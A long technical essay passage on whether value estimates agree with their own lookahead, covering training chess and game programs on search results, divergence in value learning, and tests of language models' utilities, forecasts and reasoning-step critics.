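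*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) tests a chess network without search. It compares the network's direct rating of a puzzle position with the average of its ratings after each legal move, weighted by the probability that the network would play that move. This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, so the average includes the network's weaker moves. The probability of a draw was higher in the direct rating than in the weighted average, by a mean of 8.0 percentage points on puzzles the network solved and 6.2 points on a group it failed to solve.

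These gaps show that the network's forecasts of draws are inconsistent, but they don't determine the residual in its expected score. If the lookahead moves 8 percentage points from draws to wins, the expected score rises by 0.08 on Leela's scale, but if it moves 4 to wins and 4 to losses, the score doesn't change.

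## Whether training on search results removes the inconsistency

Searching leaves the evaluator unchanged, so an agent that relies on search has to repeat the same corrections at every decision. Training can store the corrections by moving the evaluator's direct rating of a position towards the value that a search returned. Veness, Silver and colleagues write in *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* that if training made an evaluator match its own search of depth D, searching k levels with the new evaluator would be equivalent to searching k + D levels with the old one. Repeating the training would add more levels without slowing play.

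In theory, this process should end in a consistent evaluator. Suppose V equals its own depth-h search at every state, so that V = TʰV. When γ is below 1, V⋆ is the only function with this property, so V has no residual anywhere. Without discounting, V can match its own search and still have residuals. In the earlier example of two states that swap ratings at every backup, two backups restore the original ratings of 1 and 0. The evaluator therefore matches its depth-two search exactly, but its residuals are +1 and −1.

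### Correcting one state at a time

A learner usually corrects a few states at a time, and each correction can affect the residuals of others. In the problem with states S, L and R, suppose it starts with S:

| Step | S | L | R | Residual at S | Residual at L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Set S to its lookahead value | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Set L to its lookahead value | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
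| Set S to its lookahead value again | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Correcting the value of L reopens the gap between the value of S and its lookahead value, because the lookahead value depends on L. A learner that started with the positions next to the endings and worked backwards would have needed only one sweep.

A depth-two search from S works in that order, since it computes the value of L before the value of S. If the agent trains on both values, all its ratings become correct. If it trains only on the value of S, its rating of S becomes 0.6 but its rating of L stays at 0.4. The rating of S is then correct but has a residual of +0.1, because the evaluator's ratings of L and R still imply a value of only 0.5 for S.

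When paths can return to an earlier state, no update order is guaranteed to make every value consistent in one sweep. Repeated sweeps still converge if γ is below 1, because each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

### What each program copies into its evaluator

Samuel's checkers program had many successors, including TDLeaf, which Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver introduced in *TDLeaf(λ)*, and AlphaZero. They differ in which ratings they adjust and in what they adjust them towards:

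| Method | Ratings that training adjusts | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program | The position before a move | Search value after the move and the reply |
| TDLeaf | The leaf at the end of the search's best line | Search values later in the game |
| RootStrap | The current position | Search value of the same position |
| TreeStrap | Every position inside the search tree | Its value in the same search |
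| AlphaZero | Positions from games against itself | Final result of the game |
| MuZero | States the agent has visited | Rewards over several steps, plus the discounted search value of the state reached |

Minimax passes one leaf's rating up to the root, so TDLeaf trains that leaf's rating to change the root's value directly. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how heavily changes in value later in the game count towards the correction.

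Baxter and colleagues tested the method on KnightCap, a chess program that played on a public internet server. KnightCap began with standard piece values and a weight of zero for everything else. Its rating rose from 1650 to about 2110 in 308 games. TD-directed, a variant that chose its moves by search but compared only the direct evaluations of successive positions, gained 200 rating points in 300 games. In backgammon, 50,000 more games with either method did not significantly improve a network already trained by ordinary temporal-difference learning. The researchers suggest that the best backgammon network for a one-move search is already close to the best for a two-move search.

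Samuel's program and TDLeaf both take their targets from later in the game, so the targets depend on the opponent's moves. If the opponent blunders, the search value jumps, and training raises the rating of the earlier position even if that rating was correct. According to Veness and colleagues, KnightCap's developers had to discard examples in which the opponent blundered or moved unpredictably. Self-play wasn't a good alternative, since after 600 games against itself, KnightCap lost by 89 points to 11 to the version that had trained on the server.

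RootStrap and TreeStrap, both from Veness and colleagues, avoid the problem by taking the rating and its target from the same search. They reduce the difference between V's direct rating and the value from its own deeper search. They hold the search value fixed during each update, so the direct rating moves towards it.

Their faster version uses alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips lines that can't affect the choice at the root. This search gives only an upper or lower bound for most positions, so training corrects a rating only if it violates the bound. If the upper bound is 0.3, for instance, training lowers a rating of 0.5 but doesn't change a rating of 0.2.

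Veness and colleagues compared the methods in Meep, a chess program whose evaluator was a weighted sum of 1,812 features. All versions began with small random weights and learned only from games against themselves. In a tournament of about 16,000 games, the untrained program had an Elo rating of 250, while TDLeaf reached 1068, RootStrap 1362 and TreeStrap 2157. These ratings aren't comparable with those of human players. RootStrap and this version of TreeStrap used the same search during training, so most of the 795-point difference between them presumably comes from training on the whole tree.

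Their explanation is that a search tree contains many positions that result from unnatural moves and rarely occur in real games. An evaluator trained only on real games may rate these positions badly, and the errors can travel up the tree and change which move is chosen. This fits the example above, where correcting S alone left L wrong. But the tournament measured strength, not residuals, so it is only indirect evidence that TreeStrap made the evaluator more consistent.

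AlphaZero uses its search less directly. It trains its policy on the share of visits that the search gave to each move, but trains its value network on the final result of the game (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023, *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*). V's ratings don't enter this target, so errors in them can affect it only by changing the moves. But the target is very noisy, because every position in a game gets the same label. On a scale from −1 to 1, results from an evenly balanced position without draws have a standard deviation of 1, so estimating the average with a standard error of 0.1 would take 100 independent games.

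If V learned the average results perfectly, it would be the value function of the self-play policy and would satisfy the Bellman equation for that policy. But this consistency would only be a by-product of accuracy, because AlphaZero's training objective doesn't compare the ratings of successive positions.

MuZero's target consists of some real rewards followed by a search value. It is less noisy than a full game's result but can pass on errors from V through the search. Trudeau and Bowling also describe MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that searches old positions again with the latest network and trains on the new results. This updates old targets after the network has improved, as the final step in the S, L and R table did for S.

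### When repetition closes every gap

Suppose that each round of training searches h steps ahead from every state and fits a new evaluator to the results. If the fit were perfect, each round would multiply the largest value error by at most γʰ. If the fit is off by at most ε at every state, a round that starts with a largest error of d ends with one of at most γʰd + ε. After many rounds the largest error is therefore at most about

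ε / (1 − γʰ)

With γ = 0.99, this is 100ε when h = 1 and about 10.5ε when h = 10. Deeper search helps here because it makes the fitting errors from earlier rounds shrink faster.

For ε to be zero, the training has to include every relevant state, and the search has to compute the backups accurately. For every V that the evaluator can represent, it must also be able to represent the backed-up function TV, a property called Bellman completeness. Being able to represent V⋆ isn't enough, because training passes through other functions before reaching it. A table with a separate entry for every state is Bellman complete, but an evaluator with few parameters usually isn't.

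Without completeness, training can converge with some residuals still nonzero. Suppose an evaluator can't tell L from R and must rate them equally. Their lookahead values are 0.6 and 0.5, so if both are equally common in the training data, the best shared rating is 0.55. S then gets 0.55 as well. Further rounds don't change these ratings because the targets at L and R stay the same, so the residuals remain −0.05 at L and +0.05 at R.

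This result is a projected fixed point, meaning backing up the ratings and then fitting the closest function the evaluator can represent gives the same ratings. It also depends on the training data. If R were nine times as common as L, the shared rating would be 0.51.

Imperfect fitting also limits the consistency of chess networks that are trained to imitate a search engine and then play without searching. If a network copies TʰV to within ε at every state, its largest residual is at most γʰ times V's largest residual, plus (1 + γ)ε. The second term arises because the network's rating can be off by ε in one direction while its lookahead value is off by γε in the other. In chess, where γ = 1, a network that copied perfectly consistent values to within 0.05 could still have ratings that differ from its lookahead values by 0.1.

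### When training makes the errors grow

Repeated fitting can also diverge, even if the evaluator can represent the true values exactly. Suppose state C leads to state D and D leads back to itself, with no rewards, so both states are worth 0. The evaluator has a single weight w and rates C at w and D at 2w, so w = 0 gives both true values.

With w = 1 and γ = 0.9, the ratings are 1 and 2, and both lookahead values are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. No single w gives both states a rating of 1.8. If the two states count equally, the w with the smallest squared error is 1.08. Each later round multiplies w by 1.08 again, so after 50 rounds it is about 47. Each round finds the best possible fit to its targets, but raising w also raises the next round's targets, so the gap between the ratings and the targets grows by 8% per round.

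If D were common enough in the training data, the evaluator would converge to the right answer. An agent in this environment spends almost all its time at D, where the lookahead value is always 10% closer to zero than the rating. If C makes up less than a third of the data, w shrinks in every round.

Baird gave an example in which training diverges even though the evaluator could represent any ratings. There are seven states and no rewards. Under the policy being evaluated, every state, including the seventh, leads to the seventh. The evaluator has eight weights. It rates state i at 2wᵢ + w₈ for the first six states and rates the seventh at w₇ + 2w₈.

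Suppose w₇ is 10 and the other weights are 1. The first six states then have ratings of 3 and the seventh has a rating of 12. With γ = 0.99, the target for every state is 11.88. Now make one small correction, with a step size of 0.01 and all seven states counting equally:

| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of each of the first six states | 3 | 3.127 |
| Rating of the seventh state | 12 | 12.151 |
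| Target for every state | 11.88 | 12.030 |
| Gap between the first six states and their target | 8.88 | 8.903 |

The correction raises the first six ratings, but much of the increase comes from w₈, which counts twice in the rating of the seventh state. The target therefore moves further than the ratings do. As the corrections continue, the weights grow without limit.

Such failures come from a combination that researchers call the deadly triad: the evaluator shares weights between states, its targets include its own ratings, and the training data contain states in different proportions from those the policy would visit. For evaluators that are weighted sums of features, any two of these without the third are safe. Fitting each set of targets completely before computing the next would prevent the failure in Baird's example, because that evaluator can represent every set of targets, but it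 wouldn't prevent the failure in the example with C and D.

Training on search results can easily involve all three. TreeStrap trains on positions that its own play would rarely reach. This improves its coverage but moves it further from the conditions under which theorists can prove convergence. Baxter and colleagues note that the usual convergence proof for temporal-difference learning applies to weighted sums of features when the choice of moves doesn't depend on the weights. It doesn't cover neural networks, or any program that uses its evaluator to choose its moves.

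Samuel ran into a milder instability. His program at first compared each new search value with a score computed before the latest change of weights. The weights oscillated until he had the program recompute the old score with the new weights before comparing.

### Using search for the moves but not for the values

Efroni and colleagues found another way for training to go wrong, even with exact backups and a separate rating for every state. Suppose an agent chooses its moves by searching h steps ahead. To train V at a state, it follows those moves for m steps, adds up the discounted rewards and adds V's discounted rating of the state it reaches. The search affects the target only through the choice of moves. In the worst case, one round of this procedure multiplies the largest value error by

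γᵐ + γʰ

which can be more than 1. With γ = 0.9 and h = 2, the factor is below 1 only if m is at least 16. With γ = 0.99 and h = 10, m must be at least 234.

They prove that this factor is attainable with a four-state example, described here for γ = 0.9, h = 2 and m = 1. From A the agent can go up to U, which gives a reward of 1 immediately and 1 at every later step, so the true value of both A and U is 10. It can also go right to B for an immediate reward of 1.9. At B it can stay or move to Z, with no further reward either way. The evaluator rates B, whose true value is 0, at −10 and the other three states at 0, so its largest error is 10.

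A two-step search from A values going up at 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. It also values going right at 1.9, because the agent could continue from B to Z, which has a rating of 0. Suppose the agent breaks the tie by going right. The target for A is then the immediate reward plus the discounted rating of B:

1.9 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7.1

The error at A has grown from 10 to 17.1, which is 1.71 (0.9 + 0.81) times its original size. The search had already looked past B's bad rating when it chose the move, but the target still uses that rating.

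The remedy is to replace V in the targets with Tʰ⁻¹V, the values the search has already computed for the states just after the root. In the example, A then gets 1.9, with an error of 8.1. Efroni and colleagues prove that this replacement restores the factor of γʰ. When m is greater than 1, the proof also requires that no state's value in Tʰ⁻¹V exceeds its lookahead value under the chosen policy, a one-sided form of Bellman consistency. Lowering every initial rating by a large enough constant satisfies this condition without changing any of the agent's moves.

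If each round adds an error of at most ε to the values, the policy's eventual loss is at most

2γʰε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γʰ))

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 19,800ε for h = 1 and about 1,900ε for h = 10. For an agent that didn't retrain, the same increase in depth lowered the bound by less than a tenth. The larger improvement here comes from training on the search results in every round.

The theorem shows only that the ordinary method can increase the error in one round. Efroni and colleagues didn't prove that the ordinary method ever fails to converge, and it did converge in their noise-free experiments on small grid worlds. But it sometimes needed about ten times as many simulator calls as the improved method, and the difference was largest when m was small. When they added noise to the evaluations, the improved method found better policies.

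They suggest that their result explains why TDLeaf outperformed TD-directed, which ignored the search values in training. They also suggest that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, might benefit from the same change. That benefit is less clear, because a game played to its end gives a real result instead of a rating.

### Optimal play with wrong values

AlphaZero has a different weakness that comes from positions it never trains on. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) looked for it in games small enough to have known solutions. They trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe until it played optimally against a perfect opponent, then compared its value network with the true value of every legal position.

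Many of the value network's ratings were badly wrong, and the errors were largest for positions that had rarely or never come up in training. In some positions the network confidently predicted a loss when the player to move could force a win. The policy often chose the winning move in these positions. If that move wins immediately, the position's lookahead value is +1 under the rules, so a rating near −1 has a residual of almost −2. A search one move deep finds the win without using the bad rating, which is how AlphaZero could play perfectly despite it.

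Grupen and colleagues trace the contradiction to AlphaZero's objective, which scores the policy and the value network separately and doesn't require them to agree. To measure the disagreement, they build a second policy from the value network, giving each move a probability proportional to eᵛ, where v is the network's rating of the position the move leads to. They then compute the KL divergence between the search's move probabilities and this second policy.

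However, the measure isn't zero for a perfect network. Suppose one of nine moves wins and the others lose, the network rates all nine resulting positions correctly, and the search always picks the winning move. Because ratings lie between −1 and 1, the second policy gives the winning move a probability of only 48%, and the divergence is 0.73. The measure also differs from a Bellman residual because it ignores the network's rating of the current position.

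Their remedy has two parts. During self-play, the program chooses some moves from the search's probabilities and others from the value-based policy, so that both have to lead to good play. It also rotates, reflects or swaps the colours of each training position, then adds the version whose rating differs most from the original's. The paper reports reductions of up to 76% in policy-value disagreement, up to 50% in error on unfamiliar positions and up to 55% in average value error, all compared with unmodified AlphaZero. The two largest figures come from tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board:

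| Game | Value error, AlphaZero | Value error, modified | Disagreement, AlphaZero | Disagreement, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 2.63 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.327 |
| Connect Four | 2.36 | 1.29 | 0.975 | 0.425 |

These averages cover only positions that Grupen and colleagues selected because AlphaZero misjudged them. To find these positions, they had AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself, making the move that its search considered least likely. On the 4×4 board, three separately trained copies had all made large errors in the selected positions. A new program would probably do somewhat better on these positions even without the remedy, so the averages may overstate the general improvement. On the full set of ordinary tic-tac-toe positions, which doesn't have this problem, the modified program made very large errors in 0.6% of positions, about a seventh as many as AlphaZero.

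Better coverage alone also fixed most of the value errors. When Grupen and colleagues started AlphaZero's training games from random legal positions, very large errors almost disappeared, but policy-value disagreement was higher than in ordinary AlphaZero. They take this as evidence that accurate values don't guarantee agreement. Part of the difference could come from the measure itself, since disagreement can score high even when the values are perfect.

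Random starting positions are impractical in larger games. Trudeau and Bowling instead start many training games from an archive of positions that the program has already visited or searched. Their method, Go-Exploit, learned faster than AlphaZero in Connect Four and in Go on a 9×9 board. They attribute this partly to games from later positions being shorter, which gives the program more independent results for the same amount of play. Their experiments, like those with TreeStrap, measured playing strength and not consistency.

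Leela follows AlphaZero's design, and extensive self-play had made it superhuman with search. In Fluri and colleagues' single-node tests, its evaluations were still often inconsistent, even in ordinary middlegame positions.

Go programs also have weaknesses that survive self-play. Grupen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Wang and colleagues beat a professional-level program of the AlphaZero type with simple moves that amateurs can easily counter. Lan and colleagues found the same year that small changes to positions or moves could also make such programs fail. Grupen and colleagues suspect that contradictions like those in tic-tac-toe cause these failures, but they didn't test this in Go.

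### Penalising the disagreement directly

Training can also penalise the disagreement directly. Path consistency, a modification of AlphaZero's training, penalises ratings that differ from the average along a line of best play, because all positions on that line have the same value from one player's point of view. For agents that learn a model of their environment, methods for self-consistent models and values similarly penalise differences between the value function's estimates and the lookahead values that the learned model implies.

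The penalty can improve accuracy when the errors are independent. Suppose four positions in a forced sequence all have a true value of 0.5, but noisy game results lead to ratings of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The penalty pulls the ratings towards their average, which is also 0.5. If every rating were instead 0.3 too high, the ratings would be consistent, so the penalty would be zero and the error would remain.

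The penalty can also make a good rating worse. Suppose training on game results alone would give ratings of 0.8 before a forced move and 0.4 after it, and the second is correct. Training that gives equal weight to the squared error of each rating and to the squared difference between them would instead give 0.67 and 0.53, which improves the first rating but makes the second less accurate. Veness and colleagues avoid this by holding the search value fixed, provided the search value is the better of the two, which is likely if the search has reached the end of the game.

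An agent that also learns its model can remove a disagreement in a third way, by changing the model. If it rates S at 0.7 and R at 0.5, it could become self-consistent by predicting a reward of 0.2 for moving from S to R, even though the game has no such reward. Training on real transitions would correct the prediction, but only where the agent has data.

### When the environment changes

An evaluator that training has made fully consistent can still become inconsistent if the environment changes. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, study this in 8×8 grid mazes. Two walls in each maze have openings, which the researchers move after training. The search uses the new layout, but the value network still rates positions as if the openings had not moved.

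A search can take a long time to overcome such ratings. Walking into a wall carries no penalty in these mazes and leaves the agent in place, so only discounting lowers the value of trying again. Suppose γ = 0.95 and V rates the square in front of a closed opening at 0.9, while going around is worth 0.5. A line of failed attempts must then be 12 moves long before its value, 0.95¹² × 0.9 ≈ 0.49, falls below the detour's.

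Tamassia and Böhmer make three changes to the search. It always follows the moves with the highest estimated value, which produces deeper trees. It keeps the relevant part of the tree after each real move instead of starting again. It also removes any move that returns to a state already on the current path, which eliminates the repeated attempts in the example. Each change helped only modestly on its own, but together they made the agent navigate almost optimally even with a small search budget. Tamassia and Böhmer don't retrain the value network, so its ratings stay wrong for the new maze and the search has to correct them again on every run.

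## Language models' valuations tested against their own lookahead

The chess programs and maze agents output a number for each state. A language model outputs text, so a tester first has to infer from its answers how it values different situations. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* by having models make thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes.

### From choices to numbers

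The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. Each prompt presented two of them as options A and B, and the model had to reply with one letter. Each model answered each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order. The share of answers in favour of an outcome estimates the probability that the model chooses it.

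They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the utility of an outcome x varies from answer to answer around a mean μₓ, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σₓ. The language model chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the model chooses x 76% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones, and the fitted means serve as V.

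With 500 outcomes, this takes 1,000 parameters. The researchers fitted them to 8,965 pairs, about 7% of all pairs, and checked the results on others. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of choices on these other pairs, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to random answers. In the larger models, a linear function of the network's internal activations predicted choices almost as well, which suggests that these models represent something like a value for each outcome.

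*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted, on average, 94.4% of held-out choices about religions, animals, countries and policies.

These results show that a model's choices nearly fit a single ranking. They don't test Bellman consistency, because none of the outcomes has to lead to another. The Bellman equation also averages over chance, so the values need to be on the right scale as well as in the right order. Here the scale comes from the assumption about noise, which places two outcomes far apart if the model nearly always chooses the same one. The model may use a different scale when outcomes are uncertain.

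### Lotteries

A lottery is a simple test of the utility scale. It gives no reward itself and its possible next states are known, so its utility should be the average of their utilities, weighted by probability. For example, the utility of a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing should be halfway between the utility of $100 and the utility of nothing.

Mazeika and colleagues measured the average absolute gap between each lottery's utility and this weighted average. More capable models had smaller gaps, with a correlation of −0.87 between the gap and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The plotted gaps range from about 1.0 down to about 0.3. Utilities mostly lie between −3 and 3, so even the best models were off by about 5% of that range.

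When the prompt states the probabilities, a model can pass by doing arithmetic, so the researchers also used events whose probabilities the model had to judge. For example, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with the average utility over the candidates who might win. The correlation was weaker, at −0.68. This method is closer to a test of the model's own lookahead, but a tester whose probabilities differ from the model's will find a gap even if the model is consistent.

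### Twenty small processes

The most direct test in the study concerns instrumental value, the value a situation has because of what it leads to. Mazeika and colleagues designed 20 processes, each with two starting states and two final states. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of promotion and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving the company. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%.

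For each process, the researchers looked for the rewards at the two final states that brought the resulting value function closest to the model's four utilities. They call the remaining mismatch the instrumentality loss. They describe it in words and give no formula, so its absolute size is hard to interpret.

Suppose a model's utilities are 1 for the promotion, −1 for burning out, 0.5 for working hard and −0.5 for not working hard. The table compares the two starting states with their lookahead values, first with the original probabilities and then with the probabilities for the two starting states swapped:

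| Starting state | Utility | Lookahead, original | Residual | Lookahead, swapped | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob works hard | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 | −0.6 | +1.1 |
| Bob doesn't | −0.5 | −0.6 | +0.1 | 0.4 | −0.9 |

The best-fitting value function is closer to the utilities than these residuals suggest, because the fit can also adjust the final rewards. The least-squares fit differs from each of the four original utilities by about 0.05.

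With realistic probabilities, the loss fell as MMLU scores rose. The correlation was −0.56, so differences in MMLU score account for about 31% of the variation in loss. With unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the correlation was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero with a few dozen models. Mazeika and colleagues report that the losses were also much higher with unrealistic probabilities, but their charts show similar ranges, about 0.1 to 0.6 for realistic probabilities and 0.15 to 0.5 for unrealistic ones. The difference in loss probably comes mainly from the more capable models.

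How to interpret the high loss also depends on whether the models saw the unrealistic probabilities, which the description doesn't make clear. If they didn't, even a consistent evaluator should have a high loss, because its utilities reflect the chances it expects. If they did, a consistent evaluator should have changed its utilities to match, so the high loss shows that the models failed to look ahead.

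### How much the processes can show

Each process gives four utilities and has two fitted rewards, which leaves two constraints per process, or 40 across all 20. This is enough for a random set of utilities to fail, but a model that is indifferent between all four states of a process satisfies that process's two constraints exactly.

The count also depends on the assumption that only final states have rewards. If the fit also included an adjustable reward for each starting state, every model would pass perfectly.

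A model could also get a low loss without looking ahead, by giving higher utilities to descriptions that sound more pleasant. Working hard sounds better than not trying, and promotion sounds better than burnout, so such a model could produce the utilities in the table. It would also fail when the probabilities are swapped, so the unrealistic condition doesn't rule out this explanation. A more informative test would use processes in which an unpleasant start makes a good ending more likely, such as painful surgery that cures a disease.

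Although Mazeika and colleagues call the processes two-step, each has only one transition. The test therefore can't show whether small residuals add up to a large value error over a longer sequence. Longer processes would also be harder to fit by chance, since each additional layer of two states adds two constraints but no free rewards. Because Bob's chances depend only on his starting state, the test also doesn't measure whether a model values a situation according to the best action available there.

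A separate experiment on delayed payments gives some reason to doubt that one-step consistency extends to longer periods. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts 1 to 60 months later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay of n months divides the value of a payment by 1 + kn. The hyperbolic fit improved as models became more capable, but the fit of a constant discount factor didn't.

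Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference as time passes. With k = 0.1 per month, an agent values $1,500 in six months at about $938, so it prefers $1,000 now. A year earlier, it would have valued the $1,500 at about $536 and the $1,000 at about $455, so it would have preferred the $1,500. An agent with a fixed discount factor never reverses its preference like this, because waiting multiplies both values by the same factor. However, every question in the experiment was about a choice made in the present, so no reversals were observed.

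None of these experiments reports residuals at successive states over a longer sequence. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for the stated preferences of current language models.

### Objections to forced choices

All these utilities depend on answers to artificial questions, and small changes to a question can change the answer. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, cites findings that reordering the options or negating a statement makes models' answers less consistent. *Style over Story* (2025) reviews similar results, so it randomises the order and varies the instructions.

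Mazeika and colleagues also found order effects. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't offer that option. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns the "A" answers into a 50–50 split, which made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models.

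The improvement is good evidence that order effects don't make the choices meaningless. It doesn't establish indifference, because GPT-4o might have had no preference between the car and any amount from, say, $2,000 to $6,000. This would be a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Trying many amounts between $1,000 and $10,000 would help distinguish indifference from a gap. A forced choice can't record a gap directly, so the procedure partly assumes the completeness it is meant to test.

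However, *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* argues that forced choices have the advantage of revealing associations in models that developers have trained to answer open questions neutrally or evasively.

To check for prompt sensitivity, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, changed the option labels and placed them after long software engineering tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across these changes. This supports the overall ranking, but a residual depends on the differences between only a few ratings, so small changes affect it more. Even when two sets of utilities have the same spread and a correlation of 0.95, the difference between them has a standard deviation about 0.32 times that of either set. A difference of that size could hide a fairly large residual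 or create one where none exists.

A model may also have several rankings and mix them in its answers, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings with equal probability: A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B. Each ranking is transitive, but the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The best single set of utilities gives all three options the same value, so it predicts none of these preferences.

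Studies also disagree about whether the utilities guide behaviour. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between utilities and behaviour, even though its utility fits were accurate. If the utilities don't guide what a model does, their residuals may be a poor measure of how well it plans.

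### Forecasts and guaranteed profits

A probability forecast is also a valuation, because it gives the expected payoff of a claim that pays 1 if the event happens. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a set of forecasts. This measure is similar to the sure losses discussed earlier.

Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 0.5 probability of winning an election, a 0.6 probability of cutting taxes within a year if it wins, and a 0.4 probability of doing both. The last number should be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

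The trader answers the same questions with consistent probabilities p, q and pq. On each question, the trader earns the logarithm of its own probability for what happened, minus the logarithm of the forecaster's. If P doesn't happen, the question about Q given P is void. The trader chooses p and q to make the total profit the same whatever happens, which here gives p ≈ 0.535, q ≈ 0.652 and pq ≈ 0.348:

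| Outcome | Profit on P | Profit on Q given P | Profit on both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.0668 | 0.0826 | −0.1383 | 0.0111 |
| P but not Q | 0.0668 | −0.1383 | 0.0826 | 0.0111 |
| Not P | −0.0715 | void | 0.0826 | 0.0111 |

If the forecaster had halved its error by giving 0.35 for both together, the guaranteed profit would have been about 0.0029, roughly a quarter as much. For small errors, the score therefore behaves like a squared residual.

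In this example, the check is also a Bellman condition, because the election comes before the tax cut. A claim on both events is worth 0.4 according to the forecaster. After the election it will be worth 0.6 or nothing, with equal probability, so its lookahead value is 0.3 and its residual is +0.1. Other checks compare forecasts that don't follow one another in time:

| Requirement | Type of condition |
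|---|---|
| The probabilities of P and not-P add up to 1 | Probability rule only |
| P and Q together are no more likely than P | Probability rule only |
| The probability of both equals that of P times that of Q given P | Bellman condition if P is settled first |
| The probability of Q equals the average of its probabilities given P and given not-P, weighted by the chance of each | Bellman condition if P is settled first |
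| Today's forecast equals the expected value of tomorrow's | Bellman condition |

The third and fourth requirements use the forecaster's current answers about a hypothetical future, while the last uses the forecasts it will actually make. Before an election, a forecaster could give a probability of 0.6 conditional on the party winning, then say 0.8 once the party has won. It would pass the conditional checks but violate the Bellman equation. Detecting the violation requires asking the forecaster again after the result is known. Akke and colleagues came closer to such a test by following models' beliefs as new results came in.

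### Critics for reasoning steps

Some language models work with a critic that scores unfinished work, such as a partial solution to a mathematics problem. The score can help a search choose the next step or provide feedback during training. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) distinguishes reward models, which score only the latest step, from value models, which estimate how well the solution will turn out, and notes that researchers often blur the two. Only a value model should satisfy the Bellman equation, because a reward model might rightly give a high score to a correct but pointless step that leaves the chance of reaching the right answer unchanged.

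One way to train a value model is to have the language model finish each partial solution several times and use the fraction of correct answers as the target. The targets at neighbouring steps agree on average but not exactly. With 16 completions per target and a true success rate of 50%, the difference between two independent targets has a standard deviation of 0.18 from chance alone. Sampling more completions reduces this noise but takes more computation. Temporal-difference training instead moves each score towards the score of a later step, plus any reward in between.

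*TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic this way and measured the absolute TD error between consecutive reasoning steps. The error averaged 0.174, 38% lower than the 0.281 for an ordinary critic of reasoning steps.

These figures are TD errors rather than residuals. The language model chooses each step partly at random, so even a perfect critic has some TD error, as in the coin-toss example. The average absolute TD error is at least as large as the average absolute residual. So if those solutions came from the model whose success the critic predicts, their average absolute residual is at most 0.174.

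As with residuals, a smaller TD error doesn't prove that a critic is more accurate. Temporal-difference learning may also explain less of the reduction than it seems to. Under the paper's formulas, a correct step earns a reward between 1 and 2, and training limits each target to between 0 and 1. The one-step target for a correct step is therefore always 1, whatever the next state's score. The next score can affect the target only after an incorrect step with a small penalty. If the researchers' code follows these formulas, most of the training teaches the critic to recognise correct steps.

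The new critic was slightly better at choosing among finished solutions. When it picked one of 1,024 candidate solutions for each of 500 problems, 58.4% of its choices were correct, compared with 56.2% for the ordinary critic, a difference of 11 problems. With 128 candidates, the figures were 54.2% and 53.4%. In a second setting with Llama-3.1-8B, the new critic did worse than the ordinary one with 128 candidates and better with 1,024.

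Zhang and colleagues also used the critic to train language models. They combined its score with an automatic check of the final answer, and results were best when the check had 80% of the weight. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 47.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.6% when trained with the ordinary critic and 44.9% when trained with the check alone. The training with the ordinary critic apparently didn't include the check, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from making successive scores agree.
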